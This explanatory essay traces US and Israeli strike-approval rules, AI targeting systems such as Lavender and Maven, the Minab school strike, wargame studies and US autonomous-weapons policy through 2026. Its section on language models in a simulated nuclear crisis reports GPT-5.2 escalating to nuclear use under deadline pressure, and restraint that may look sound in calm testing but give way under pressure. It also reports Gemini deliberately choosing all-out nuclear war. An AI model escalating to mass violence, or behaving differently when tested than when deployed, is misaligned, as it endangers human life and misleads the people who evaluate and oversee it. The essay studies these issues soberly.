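Since 2013 each change of party in the White House has changed who approves American strikes in places such as Somalia and Yemen. In May 2013 President Obama issued rules requiring "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilian would die. Senior officials from several departments reviewed each person proposed as a target, and the president made the decision when the officials disagreed or the target was American.

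Trump replaced these rules in 2017 with a plan for each country that let commanders choose targets without sending every name to Washington. He also declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where looser rules applied. Airwars attributed 64 strikes in Somalia to American forces in the two years before December 2017 and 153 in the two years after, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter relaying reporting by The Intercept. Civilian deaths rose from at least 25 to at least 79, or from about 39 per 100 strikes to about 52.

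If delegation only made strikes more frequent, deaths per strike should have stayed about the same. The rise suggests strikes also became less careful, but it can't show that lower approval levels were the reason. The Intercept lists several other changes in the same period, including the new designation and more use of private contractors. Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme for finding targets, arrived in Somalia in the month that separates the two counts.

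In 2021 President Biden went back to generally requiring White House permission to target militants outside Iraq and Syria, as Antiwar.com's *Trump Eases Restrictions on Airstrikes, Special Operations Raids* describes. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive reversing this, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. The directive let high-ranking officers order strikes without White House approval if the target already had an official terrorist designation.

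In Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025), a defence official said the restrictions were eased because military leaders thought the White House had been too involved and that slow answers had let time-sensitive targets escape. National Security Council spokesman Brian Hughes told the Washington Examiner for *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* (2025) that "Biden-era bureaucracy" was stopping soldiers from doing their job. Hegseth's own public comment was "Correct", above a link to the CBS story.

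New America, a research institute that counts these strikes, recorded roughly 10 in Somalia in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. The administration had also decided to fight harder there, so the new approval level made the increase possible but may not have caused it. Reporters can rarely reach the strike sites, and counts of civilian deaths are unreliable.

### The Israeli order of 7 October 2023

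At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while Hamas gunmen were still inside Israel, the Israeli military command gave mid-ranking officers authority to approve strikes that each risked killing up to 20 civilians. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, made the order public. More than 25 of those interviewed had helped to choose or vet targets, according to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*.

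Officers of that rank had never had so much freedom to approve strikes. In earlier wars with Hamas, commanders approved many strikes only once they believed no civilian would die, and they seldom accepted a risk to 10 or more. The order also let officers bomb ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours. Previously the military had struck such men only when they were alone outdoors, according to The Jerusalem Post. The military also removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger, and on a few occasions the high command approved strikes with a greater expected toll, Dawn reports.

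The order therefore lowered the rank of the person who decided and raised the number of deaths he could accept. Kingsley reports that Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks, more than in the next eight months combined. Gaza's health authorities, who work under Hamas and don't separate fighters from civilians, put the dead for those weeks at about 15,000. A colonel under the old threshold would have had to refuse many of these strikes, so the higher threshold probably explains more of the deaths than the lower rank does.

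The attack had surprised Israeli commanders, who feared a second one, possibly from Lebanon as well. They wanted to hit thousands of targets before Hamas could reorganize, and a few generals could not have reviewed them all. The military told the Times that its rules had changed after the attack but that it had kept to the law. Ynet reports that the military denied the allegations. Kingsley reports that from November 2023, Israel let officers endanger only half as many civilians when striking low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat, though the rules stayed looser than before the war.

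An AI system called Lavender supplied many of the names. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine in April 2024, citing six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender scored people in Gaza on how closely their data resembled those of known militants, and at its peak it had marked 37,000 as suspects. The Lemkin Institute, an advocacy group, repeats his report that officers sometimes spent 20 seconds on a name, just to confirm that the person was male, although about one name in ten was wrongly marked.

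At that error rate, the list would include some 3,700 people wrongly. One officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could get through all 37,000 in about 206 hours. Of the people marked by mistake, he would catch the women but almost none of the men. His approval would satisfy the rule that a person must decide, but it would add hardly any information to the decision.

The military said Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and the error rate came from a sample of a few hundred names, so these figures are less certain than the existence of the October order. If the sources are right, the order and the list made each other's effects worse, because more officers could approve strikes and they had far more names to approve.

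### Minab

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Two years earlier they had struck about 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in one night, and Maven had helped find them, according to Airwars. In Iran they used the Maven Smart System, which is made by the software company Palantir and combines data from more than 150 sources. AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, also flagged potential targets for commanders, according to sources cited in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026).

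Nothing published so far shows that formal approval moved to a lower rank for the war in Iran. Hegseth told the Senate that "AI is not making lethal decisions". The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* records that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, also said that people made the final decisions. People may also have made the final decision in the war's worst targeting error.

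On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg's reporters spoke to officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), in the Los Angeles Times. With details from other reports, the sequence looks like this:

1. The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. By about 2017 a wall and separate entrances divided it from the base.
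2. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and wrote a note, in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The database still listed the site as military.
3. Before the war, staff fed the site into Maven with other possible targets. Much of the work of preparing target lists, which used to take hours, took several minutes.
4. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Bloomberg's sources could not explain why they expected this.
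5. None of the Pentagon's specialists in civilian harm reviewed the site. Hegseth had cut their teams by about 90 percent, and Central Command's from ten people to one.

Targeting staff also relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which cites the New York Times. That is odd, because commercial images from 2018 already show painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

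The death toll varies by source. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's count of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) cites UN and Iranian officials as saying that at least 168 people died. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, but it comes from a government at war with the United States.

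The software's share of the blame is disputed. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its product failed. The wrong label was years older than the war, and a person working by hand from the same database would have found the same label. The hurry removed the chance that someone would look at a recent photograph. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. Software could apparently have done this check, which the staff wrongly assumed it was already doing.

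David Deptula, the retired general who had advised giving engagement authority to the lowest possible level, makes the best case for speed in a large war. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* he argues that targeting procedures built for fighting insurgents are unlikely to work against an opponent like China. He may be right about such a war, but his argument doesn't apply well to Minab, because the school was a fixed site and the United States chose the day the war began. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, so they had to hit many places at the same hour, but they didn't have to check them all in the last few days.

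Two days after the Minab school strike, Hegseth complained about "stupid rules of engagement", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026). By 12 March the New York Times had reported the military's preliminary finding that the United States was responsible, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026). In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The White House replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

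The full inquiry was almost complete for months, but Hegseth's advisers said they would hold it back until after the 3 November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officially, the Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of its completion. In late November, the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, and nearly everything known about AI's part in it came from anonymous officials.

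### The hearing of September 2026

On 16 September 2026, five witnesses discussed military AI before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of House members that can hold hearings but can't pass laws. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and doubted that a person supervising several systems could spot a bad recommendation in time.

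Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA wanted the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties to state whether AI had contributed to each incident, which the law doesn't require. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, worried more about systems that rely on statistical inference. A small change in their inputs can greatly change their outputs, and investigators may be unable to reconstruct why.

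Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace was less inclined to blame the software. He noted that AI can also detect changes in satellite images, which was the check needed at Minab, and that commanders decide how many civilian deaths to accept before any system runs. He asked whether the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Without those checks, nobody can say whether machine-assisted target lists contain more errors than the old lists or whether the errors are only being produced faster.

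The witness list on the commission's page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, includes nobody from the Pentagon or from a command that uses these systems, so the commission heard little of the commanders' case for speed.

The commission opened with a story that supports delegation better than its members may have intended. In 2004, in the Iraqi city of Kirkuk, an Army squad leader named Nick Ellison met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. Ellison was far junior to any officer in the Baghdad strike cell, but he was close enough to look one of the men in the eye and see panic, and he told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding.

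## Experiments on delegating decisions under pressure

Researchers can put people in an invented crisis, change one condition and see what they do differently. They can't do the same with a real battle, by refighting Mosul under the old approval process and comparing the number of dead. The experiment closest to Eisenhower's problem was designed to answer a different question, and delegation came up in it almost by accident.

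### A threat to nuclear communications

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a crisis game to study how cyber weapons affect the risk of nuclear war. Between May 2018 and May 2020, 580 people played it in 115 teams, at places such as the Naval War College, MIT and Sandia National Laboratories. Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear power. In the first scenario, a neighbouring nuclear power took over a disputed border region. In the second, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

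Every team also got two handouts, whose contents varied at random. From these it learned whether it had a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear communications, and whether the enemy had one that could disable its own. Vulnerable teams also read that such an attack would probably succeed and would stop them from launching for an unknown time, and that it was unclear how to fix the weakness. Eisenhower wrote his instructions for much the same emergency, but in the game the head of state is alive and present.

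| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon and vulnerability | 38% of 30 teams | 11% of 26 teams |
| Cyber weapon only | 41% of 27 | 21% of 24 |
| Vulnerability only | 28% of 30 | None of 23 |
| Neither | 28% of 28 | None of 24 |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, five of the 24 teams with a cyber weapon (21 percent) used them, and no team without one did. These numbers are small, and chance alone would produce a gap of five to none about one time in 20.

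Vulnerability by itself seems to have made players more careful about firing. Among those on teams with only the vulnerability, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said it had restrained their nuclear use. Though reluctant to fire first, many vulnerable teams planned to give lower commanders or automated systems the authority to launch later.

The article doesn't report how many teams did this, because it gives shares by condition for nuclear alert and nuclear use but not for delegation. The response form reproduced in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* helps explain why. It had boxes for 16 actions, including nuclear alert and nuclear attack, but none for pre-delegation or automation, so these appear only where a team wrote them into its plan. Nobody suggested the idea to the players, which makes it more telling that several teams thought of it. But a team that would have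 delegated if asked may never have mentioned it, and the published figures can't show whether vulnerable teams delegated more often than the others. The article quotes four plans of this kind, all from vulnerable teams according to their identifying codes. This fits the theory, although the researchers chose which plans to quote.

Some of the plans set a lower threshold for nuclear use than Eisenhower's did. One team told lower commanders to retaliate for a nuclear attack or for a successful attack on the communications network, which might kill no one. Another planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch on its own if the enemy used nuclear weapons or if "we lose the war". Eisenhower's commanders could use nuclear weapons to avert a catastrophic defeat abroad, but they could not strike the Soviet Union for that reason. The released plans have no such limit.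 Both teams also planned to tell the enemy that they had delegated authority, whereas Eisenhower kept his arrangement secret.

Schneider put the finding more strongly in an interview. In *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an article for The Atlantic, Andersen reports her saying that players in many games wanted to automate their nuclear launch completely, which unsettled her more than the delegation to officers at missile sites. Andersen takes this to mean that algorithms would decide when to retaliate, but the written plans are less clear. A team that wanted to "emphasize dead hand orders" may have meant a machine or standing orders for human crews. Andersen also describes the players as former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers. Some were, but 18 percent were students or people starting their careers, and only 16 percent claimed technical or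 policy expertise in nuclear weapons.

### What a three-hour game leaves out

A game like this is a good way to find out which ideas occur to people in a crisis. Random assignment also allows fair comparisons between groups, which are impossible with historical cases. Schneider and colleagues argue that a game is more absorbing than a survey, and they have some evidence. When they gave the same scenario to one group as an online game and to another as a survey, 97.5 percent of the players answered questions about it correctly, compared with 73 percent of the survey group.

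The game can't show how often a real cabinet would delegate. A player who writes "automate" on a form has no engineer to tell him that the system doesn't exist and would take years to build, and no State Department to object. Eisenhower's instructions took about three years to draft, and some of their most dangerous provisions were removed because Lay, Gray and Eisenhower himself objected. The game's two scenarios took about three hours in total. The teams made one move in each, without a live opponent, and never saw a commander misuse the authority they had given him.

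The players also faced a different decision from Eisenhower's, because they gave permission in the middle of a crisis, while he gave it in peacetime for a crisis that might never come. In the best-documented case of leaders making that choice in a real crisis, Moscow forbade Pliyev on 27 October 1962 to use nuclear weapons without its approval. Moscow could still reach Pliyev, while the vulnerable teams had reason to fear that they would soon be unable to reach anyone. That may explain why they chose differently, but real leaders may also hold on to authority more tightly as danger grows.

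The researchers deliberately exaggerated the cyber threat. They consider it unlikely that a single attack could shut down a whole launch network, unless a state has built a very centralized one with few back-ups. The exaggeration was sensible for their purpose, because if a severe threat didn't lead to nuclear use, a milder one would be unlikely to. But it may overstate how readily teams would delegate, since milder and more realistic doubts about communications might tempt fewer of them to do so.

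### How much freedom to give an AI weapon

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, studied a less extreme step than handing over a nuclear arsenal, and one that navies may face. They asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the US president during a simulated confrontation near Taiwan. Many small Chinese militia boats had approached an American aircraft carrier and its escorts, which had a new AI weapon. In recommending rules of engagement for the weapon, the teams could advise against using it, allow it for automated targeting, or let it operate fully automatically.

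The researchers varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained. Neither had a measurable effect on what the human teams chose, although a sensible commander should give much less freedom to an inaccurate weapon with an unprepared crew.

Forty-eight teams are too few to establish that experts pay little attention to how well a machine works when they decide how much freedom to give it. If half the teams had an accurate weapon and half an inaccurate one, a standard test would usually miss a difference of less than about 30 percentage points. An effect of 20 points would matter in practice and could easily have gone undetected. Experts may still decide mainly on general grounds, such as their attitude to automation or their fear of war with China. That would be worrying, and it would fit the Patriot crews of 2003, who trusted their system more than its performance justified.

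In the second part of the game, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese crews. The teams then had to plan what to do next. Their choices depended on whether China wanted to escalate or to keep things as they were, which the researchers varied. This response makes the players' apparent indifference to the weapon's accuracy a little more interesting. The president was available throughout, so the game doesn't show what a captain who had lost contact would do.

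### Trust in a machine's advice

A person with formal authority over a decision can still give it up in practice by accepting whatever the machine recommends. Psychologists call this automation bias. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the habit of rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested whether people trust AI advice too much or too little in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which cites the British inquiry into the Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and let them change their answers after seeing advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers show the same pattern, a short introductory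 course might make them worse at judging the system they use, by moving them from mild distrust to overconfidence. However, the participants were members of the public and faced no consequences for wrong answers.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the public with people at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains future Army officers. The military group was less prone to automation bias and judged AI's abilities more accurately. The study calls its results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and concludes that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce the risk of such bias.

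This is encouraging, but the benefit depends on what the training teaches. The Army had trained the Patriot crew in Kuwait to trust its system. Another limitation acknowledged in the study is that the danger may come from decisions higher up in the organization, which tests of individual operators can't detect. Minab looks like such a case, because Hegseth had already cut most of the specialists who might have checked the site. Even an officer with balanced views about AI could have approved that target, because nothing on the list gave him reason to doubt it.

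### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Schneider's players didn't have to find out what their automated systems would do. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) put three language models in the leader's place and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises against one another.

On each turn a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose both a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved simultaneously. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The program had a small probability of replacing a chosen action with a more violent one, to represent miscommunication, technical failure or unauthorized action.

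Nine games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the scenario gave a time limit. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of its most extreme action in each game (all-out nuclear war = 1,000) | 175 | 900 |
| Games in which it used nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |

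A score of 175 is nuclear posturing, and 900 ranks above an explicit threat to attack the enemy's homeland. Claude's most extreme actions hardly changed with the deadline. In both groups, it typically went as far as threatening strategic nuclear war but never started one.

In two games, the accident rule escalated GPT-5.2's choice to all-out nuclear war. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and a wider nuclear campaign in the other, described in its written reasoning as "strictly limited to military targets". Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, by the fourth turn of one game.

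Payne thinks OpenAI's training may have taught GPT-5.2 a restraint that gives way under enough pressure, though he can't prove it from outside the company. If he is right, tests in calm conditions would make the system look safer than it is. A government that pre-delegated to such a system would probably do so for emergencies with little time left, when the system's behaviour would be least like what the testers had seen.

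There are good reasons to be cautious about the deadline effect. The models were told when the game would end, but they had no less time to think, since they went through the same steps on every turn. A side that is losing on the last turn has nothing to gain by waiting, so a sudden escalation may be sound play in a game that rewards aggression. The games with deadlines also had different plots, such as a threat to the regime's survival, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the plot's. He still argues that the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios for the deadline to be the likelier cause.

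The scoring also makes the overall level of violence hard to interpret. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model made even a minimal concession. In Schneider's more dangerous scenario, only 9 percent of the human teams used nuclear weapons. But her teams each made a single plan that nobody scored, while the models played for up to 40 turns under rules that gave territory to whoever escalated further, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a machine is more willing than a person to use nuclear weapons.

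War on the Rocks criticizes some commentators for taking the study as proof that AI in military decision systems must create dangerous new routes to escalation, but twenty-one games can't prove that. The three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently. The choice of model mattered in earlier work too. When Lamparth and colleagues had older OpenAI models play their Taiwan game, GPT-3.5 was more likely than GPT-4 to fire on the Chinese boats and to run the AI weapon fully automatically. None of these models could imitate individual people convincingly. Telling them that the players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change what the simulated teams did.

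### Too little time or no contact

None of these studies separates a shortage of time from a loss of contact, the two reasons for delegating that Eisenhower's instructions combined.

| Study | Shortage of time | Loss of contact | Could players hand over the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | Not varied | Threatened for some teams | Yes, by writing it into a plan |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Not varied | Not varied | Yes, to an AI weapon |
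| Payne | A last turn in some games | Not varied | No, the models already held it |

Schneider's game therefore supports the claim that fear of losing contact leads some people to delegate. It offers much less support for the claim that time pressure does, although that is the reason people give for most delegation in conventional forces. The best evidence on time pressure still comes from real cases, where it was always combined with fear, poor information or bad equipment.

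An experiment could separate the effects of time pressure and the risk of losing contact by giving some teams 15 minutes and others an hour, and telling half of each group that their communications might fail. Each team would then choose whether to keep the launch decision or give it to a named commander or a machine. To detect a rise in delegation from 30 to 50 percent, the researchers would need about 190 teams, or over 900 players, compared with the 115 teams Schneider and her colleagues assembled in two years. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* urges governments and foundations to fund more games in which people and machines decide together under pressure.

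The result would help show whether governments should spend money on sturdier communications. These would remove much of the temptation to delegate if teams did so mainly because they feared losing contact. But if teams delegated just as often with working telephones and 15 minutes to decide, better communications would hardly help, and the pressure to delegate would grow as weapons became faster.

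## US policy on machines that start engagements, 2012 to December 2026

In November 2012, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09, which set rules for handing decisions about conventional weapons to machines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved a revision in January 2023. Trump ordered another revision in June 2026, but the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

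### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It does not require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does, and nobody has to look at a target before the weapon fires. A commander could arguably satisfy the directive just by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on and what it may look for.

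The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" goes back to the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for keeping it without clearing up the ambiguity. A flexible standard is practical because a gun that must fire within five seconds leaves less time for human judgment than a drone that searches for hours. But a standard this loose also makes it very hard for an outsider to show that a weapon fails it.

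The other, more concrete design rules say that a weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. Operators must also have a clear way to switch its functions on and off. The department aims to reduce the risk of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels", which does not mean removing all risk "by never engaging targets".

How strictly officials must review a weapon depends mainly on who picks the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. An autonomous weapon selects targets for itself once someone has activated it, even if an operator can override it. Applied to some invented examples, the rules work out like this:

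| Weapon and use | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone attacks a tank column that an operator picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone searches an area for any tank of one model | Autonomous | Yes |
| Ship's gun fires at incoming missiles while a sailor can stop it | Operator-supervised defence | No |
| The same gun guards an uncrewed boat | Operator-supervised defence | No |
| Device stalls a truck's engine by itself without harming anyone | Autonomous, non-lethal and non-kinetic | No |

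Under senior review, a weapon needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve it both times. The third approval comes from the under secretary for research and engineering before development and from the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. A substantial change to the weapon's software, mission, targets or surroundings requires a new review.

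Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-identification study, ran the Pentagon office behind the 2023 revision. According to Breaking Defense, he told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

The defensive exemption fits automatic modes like those of Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot. It covers only local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", and only "materiel" (equipment) may be targeted. The directive doesn't address crewed aircraft, which are equipment with people inside. The Patriot crew that killed two British airmen in 2003 thought it was firing at a missile, so a rule about intended targets would not have protected the airmen.

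The officials who conduct the reviews may ask the deputy secretary to waive them "in cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the section's title as "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09". According to the entry, the section also adds legal reviews to an earlier law on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons.

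The public learns much less. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the three officials have refused to approve one.

### What commanders and rules of engagement decide

Most of the directive concerns the design, testing and fielding of weapons, but it also covers their "employment" and gives some duties to the heads of the combatant commands, such as Central Command. They must use each weapon as its approval allows, and they need new approval before using an exempt weapon for a purpose outside its exemption. If Central Command wanted to send a ship's defensive gun out to hunt for boats, the three officials would have to review it first.

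Suppose the Pentagon has approved a drone that searches an area for one type of missile launcher. The directive doesn't specify what rank of officer may send it out, how large the area may be, or whether the enemy must have attacked first. Whoever authorizes its use must act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The lowest rank that may send out the drone therefore depends on the rules of engagement, which commanders can change far more quickly than the Pentagon can approve a new weapon.

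The 2012 directive barred an uncrewed semi-autonomous weapon from picking new targets by itself if it lost its communications link. The 2023 revision leaves out that sentence. This may matter less than it seems, because a weapon meant to choose targets after losing its link would count as autonomous and need senior review unless exempt. But the public text has no separate rule on what an approved weapon may do after it loses its link.

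The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and anything that isn't a weapon system, which arguably leaves out software that only draws up target lists. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring far more of modern targeting under review, and officials would have to decide when a database with a ranking function counts as a weapon.

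### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon's classified networks, rejected contract changes that would have removed its bans on using the models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans.

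The government responded in February and March. Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth tried to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from foreign sabotage. Anthropic sued, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that people should make the final decision to use force. Hegseth held that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so "any lawful use" would include them. Anthropic was therefore asking for a stricter rule than the government's own.

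The Pentagon has a fair argument that elected governments should set the limits on force, and that a commander can't plan around software whose maker might forbid the mission. Anthropic knew its models' weaknesses well, and a contract was one of the few limits that a deputy secretary could not waive. The published accounts don't name any weapon in which the Pentagon wanted to use Claude this way, so the dispute seems to have been more about who sets the limit than about a system ready for use.

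### A forecast in the April doctrine

In April, the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures the armed forces use to choose what to attack. The document is unclassified, but the department hasn't released it. Bloomberg's reporters read it, and NDTV carried their story.

A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions". It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", known as human on the loop. It adds that fast wars and adversaries' AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

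Moving from approval to monitoring changes what happens when people fall behind. If 20 drones each find a target every ten minutes, a new target appears every 30 seconds on average. A supervisor who needs a minute to check each target can check only half of them. The rest wait if every attack needs his approval, but go ahead unchecked if the drones attack unless he stops them.

The chapter predicts this change, but "may require" gives no officer authority to act on the prediction. Anyone who wanted to field such drones would still need the senior review or a waiver, and a commander would still need authority under his rules of engagement to use them. Elsewhere the doctrine warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and holds commanders responsible for what happens in their areas. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't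 supply them.

Still, a prediction in official doctrine can help bring about what it predicts, because officers train from doctrine and planners consult it when they decide what forces they will need.

### The June memorandum and the missing update

On 5 June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. Officials must then review it every year. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

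The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", so a machine can't hold a place in it. But it defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop can do both, so these definitions would not stop the Pentagon from letting AI start engagements under supervision.

Trump also took the government's side on the question Anthropic had raised, without naming the company. Agencies must make sure no supplier can disable a system the troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

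In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum contains little of substance on weapons, because Trump left that to Hegseth's update. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit. He added that people must be confident it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", AP reported.

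No public report shows that Hegseth had issued the update, due in September, by early December. He may have issued it without publishing it, and the memorandum also called for a classified annex within the same 90 days. On the public record, the 2023 directive still determines who approves an autonomous weapon, and there is no newer rule on who may authorize its use.

Specialists disagreed about what the update should change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the directive does not cover the use and specific testing of AI. This is largely true of AI that only advises the people who choose targets, but the 2023 text does have testing rules for AI inside weapons.

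### "A human is always in the loop"

On 25 June the Pentagon announced new AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. The tools would use AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through a series of steps without a person directing each one. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, promised a network of agents that would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

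Bloomberg published its story on the doctrine the same day. A Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". The Joint Staff said separately that the revision had taken several years and drew on exercises and wargames.

The reply doesn't necessarily conflict with the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice and the new chapter is about the future. The reply is harder to reconcile with weapons already in service. Phalanx selects and strikes targets in automatic mode, and the directive exempts defensive guns like it from senior review. The official may not have counted Phalanx as AI, or a shot at a missile as a "critical operational decision". In that case the reply may be accurate, but nothing in the public directive obliges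 commanders to keep to the practice it describes.

Bloomberg called the doctrine the clearest sign yet of the Pentagon's focus on "removing humans from life-and-death decisions". That description goes further than the quoted passages, which also require human oversight. Campaigners want a binding requirement of "meaningful human control", which would be stronger than "appropriate levels of human judgment". UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

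### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. He set up Project Agincourt, under Owen West and Max Strasiser, to prepare it. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported their timetable on 2 December:

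- **4 December 2026:** send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics.
- **31 December 2026:** confer with Congress on the command's powers over purchasing and other matters that usually belong to the services.
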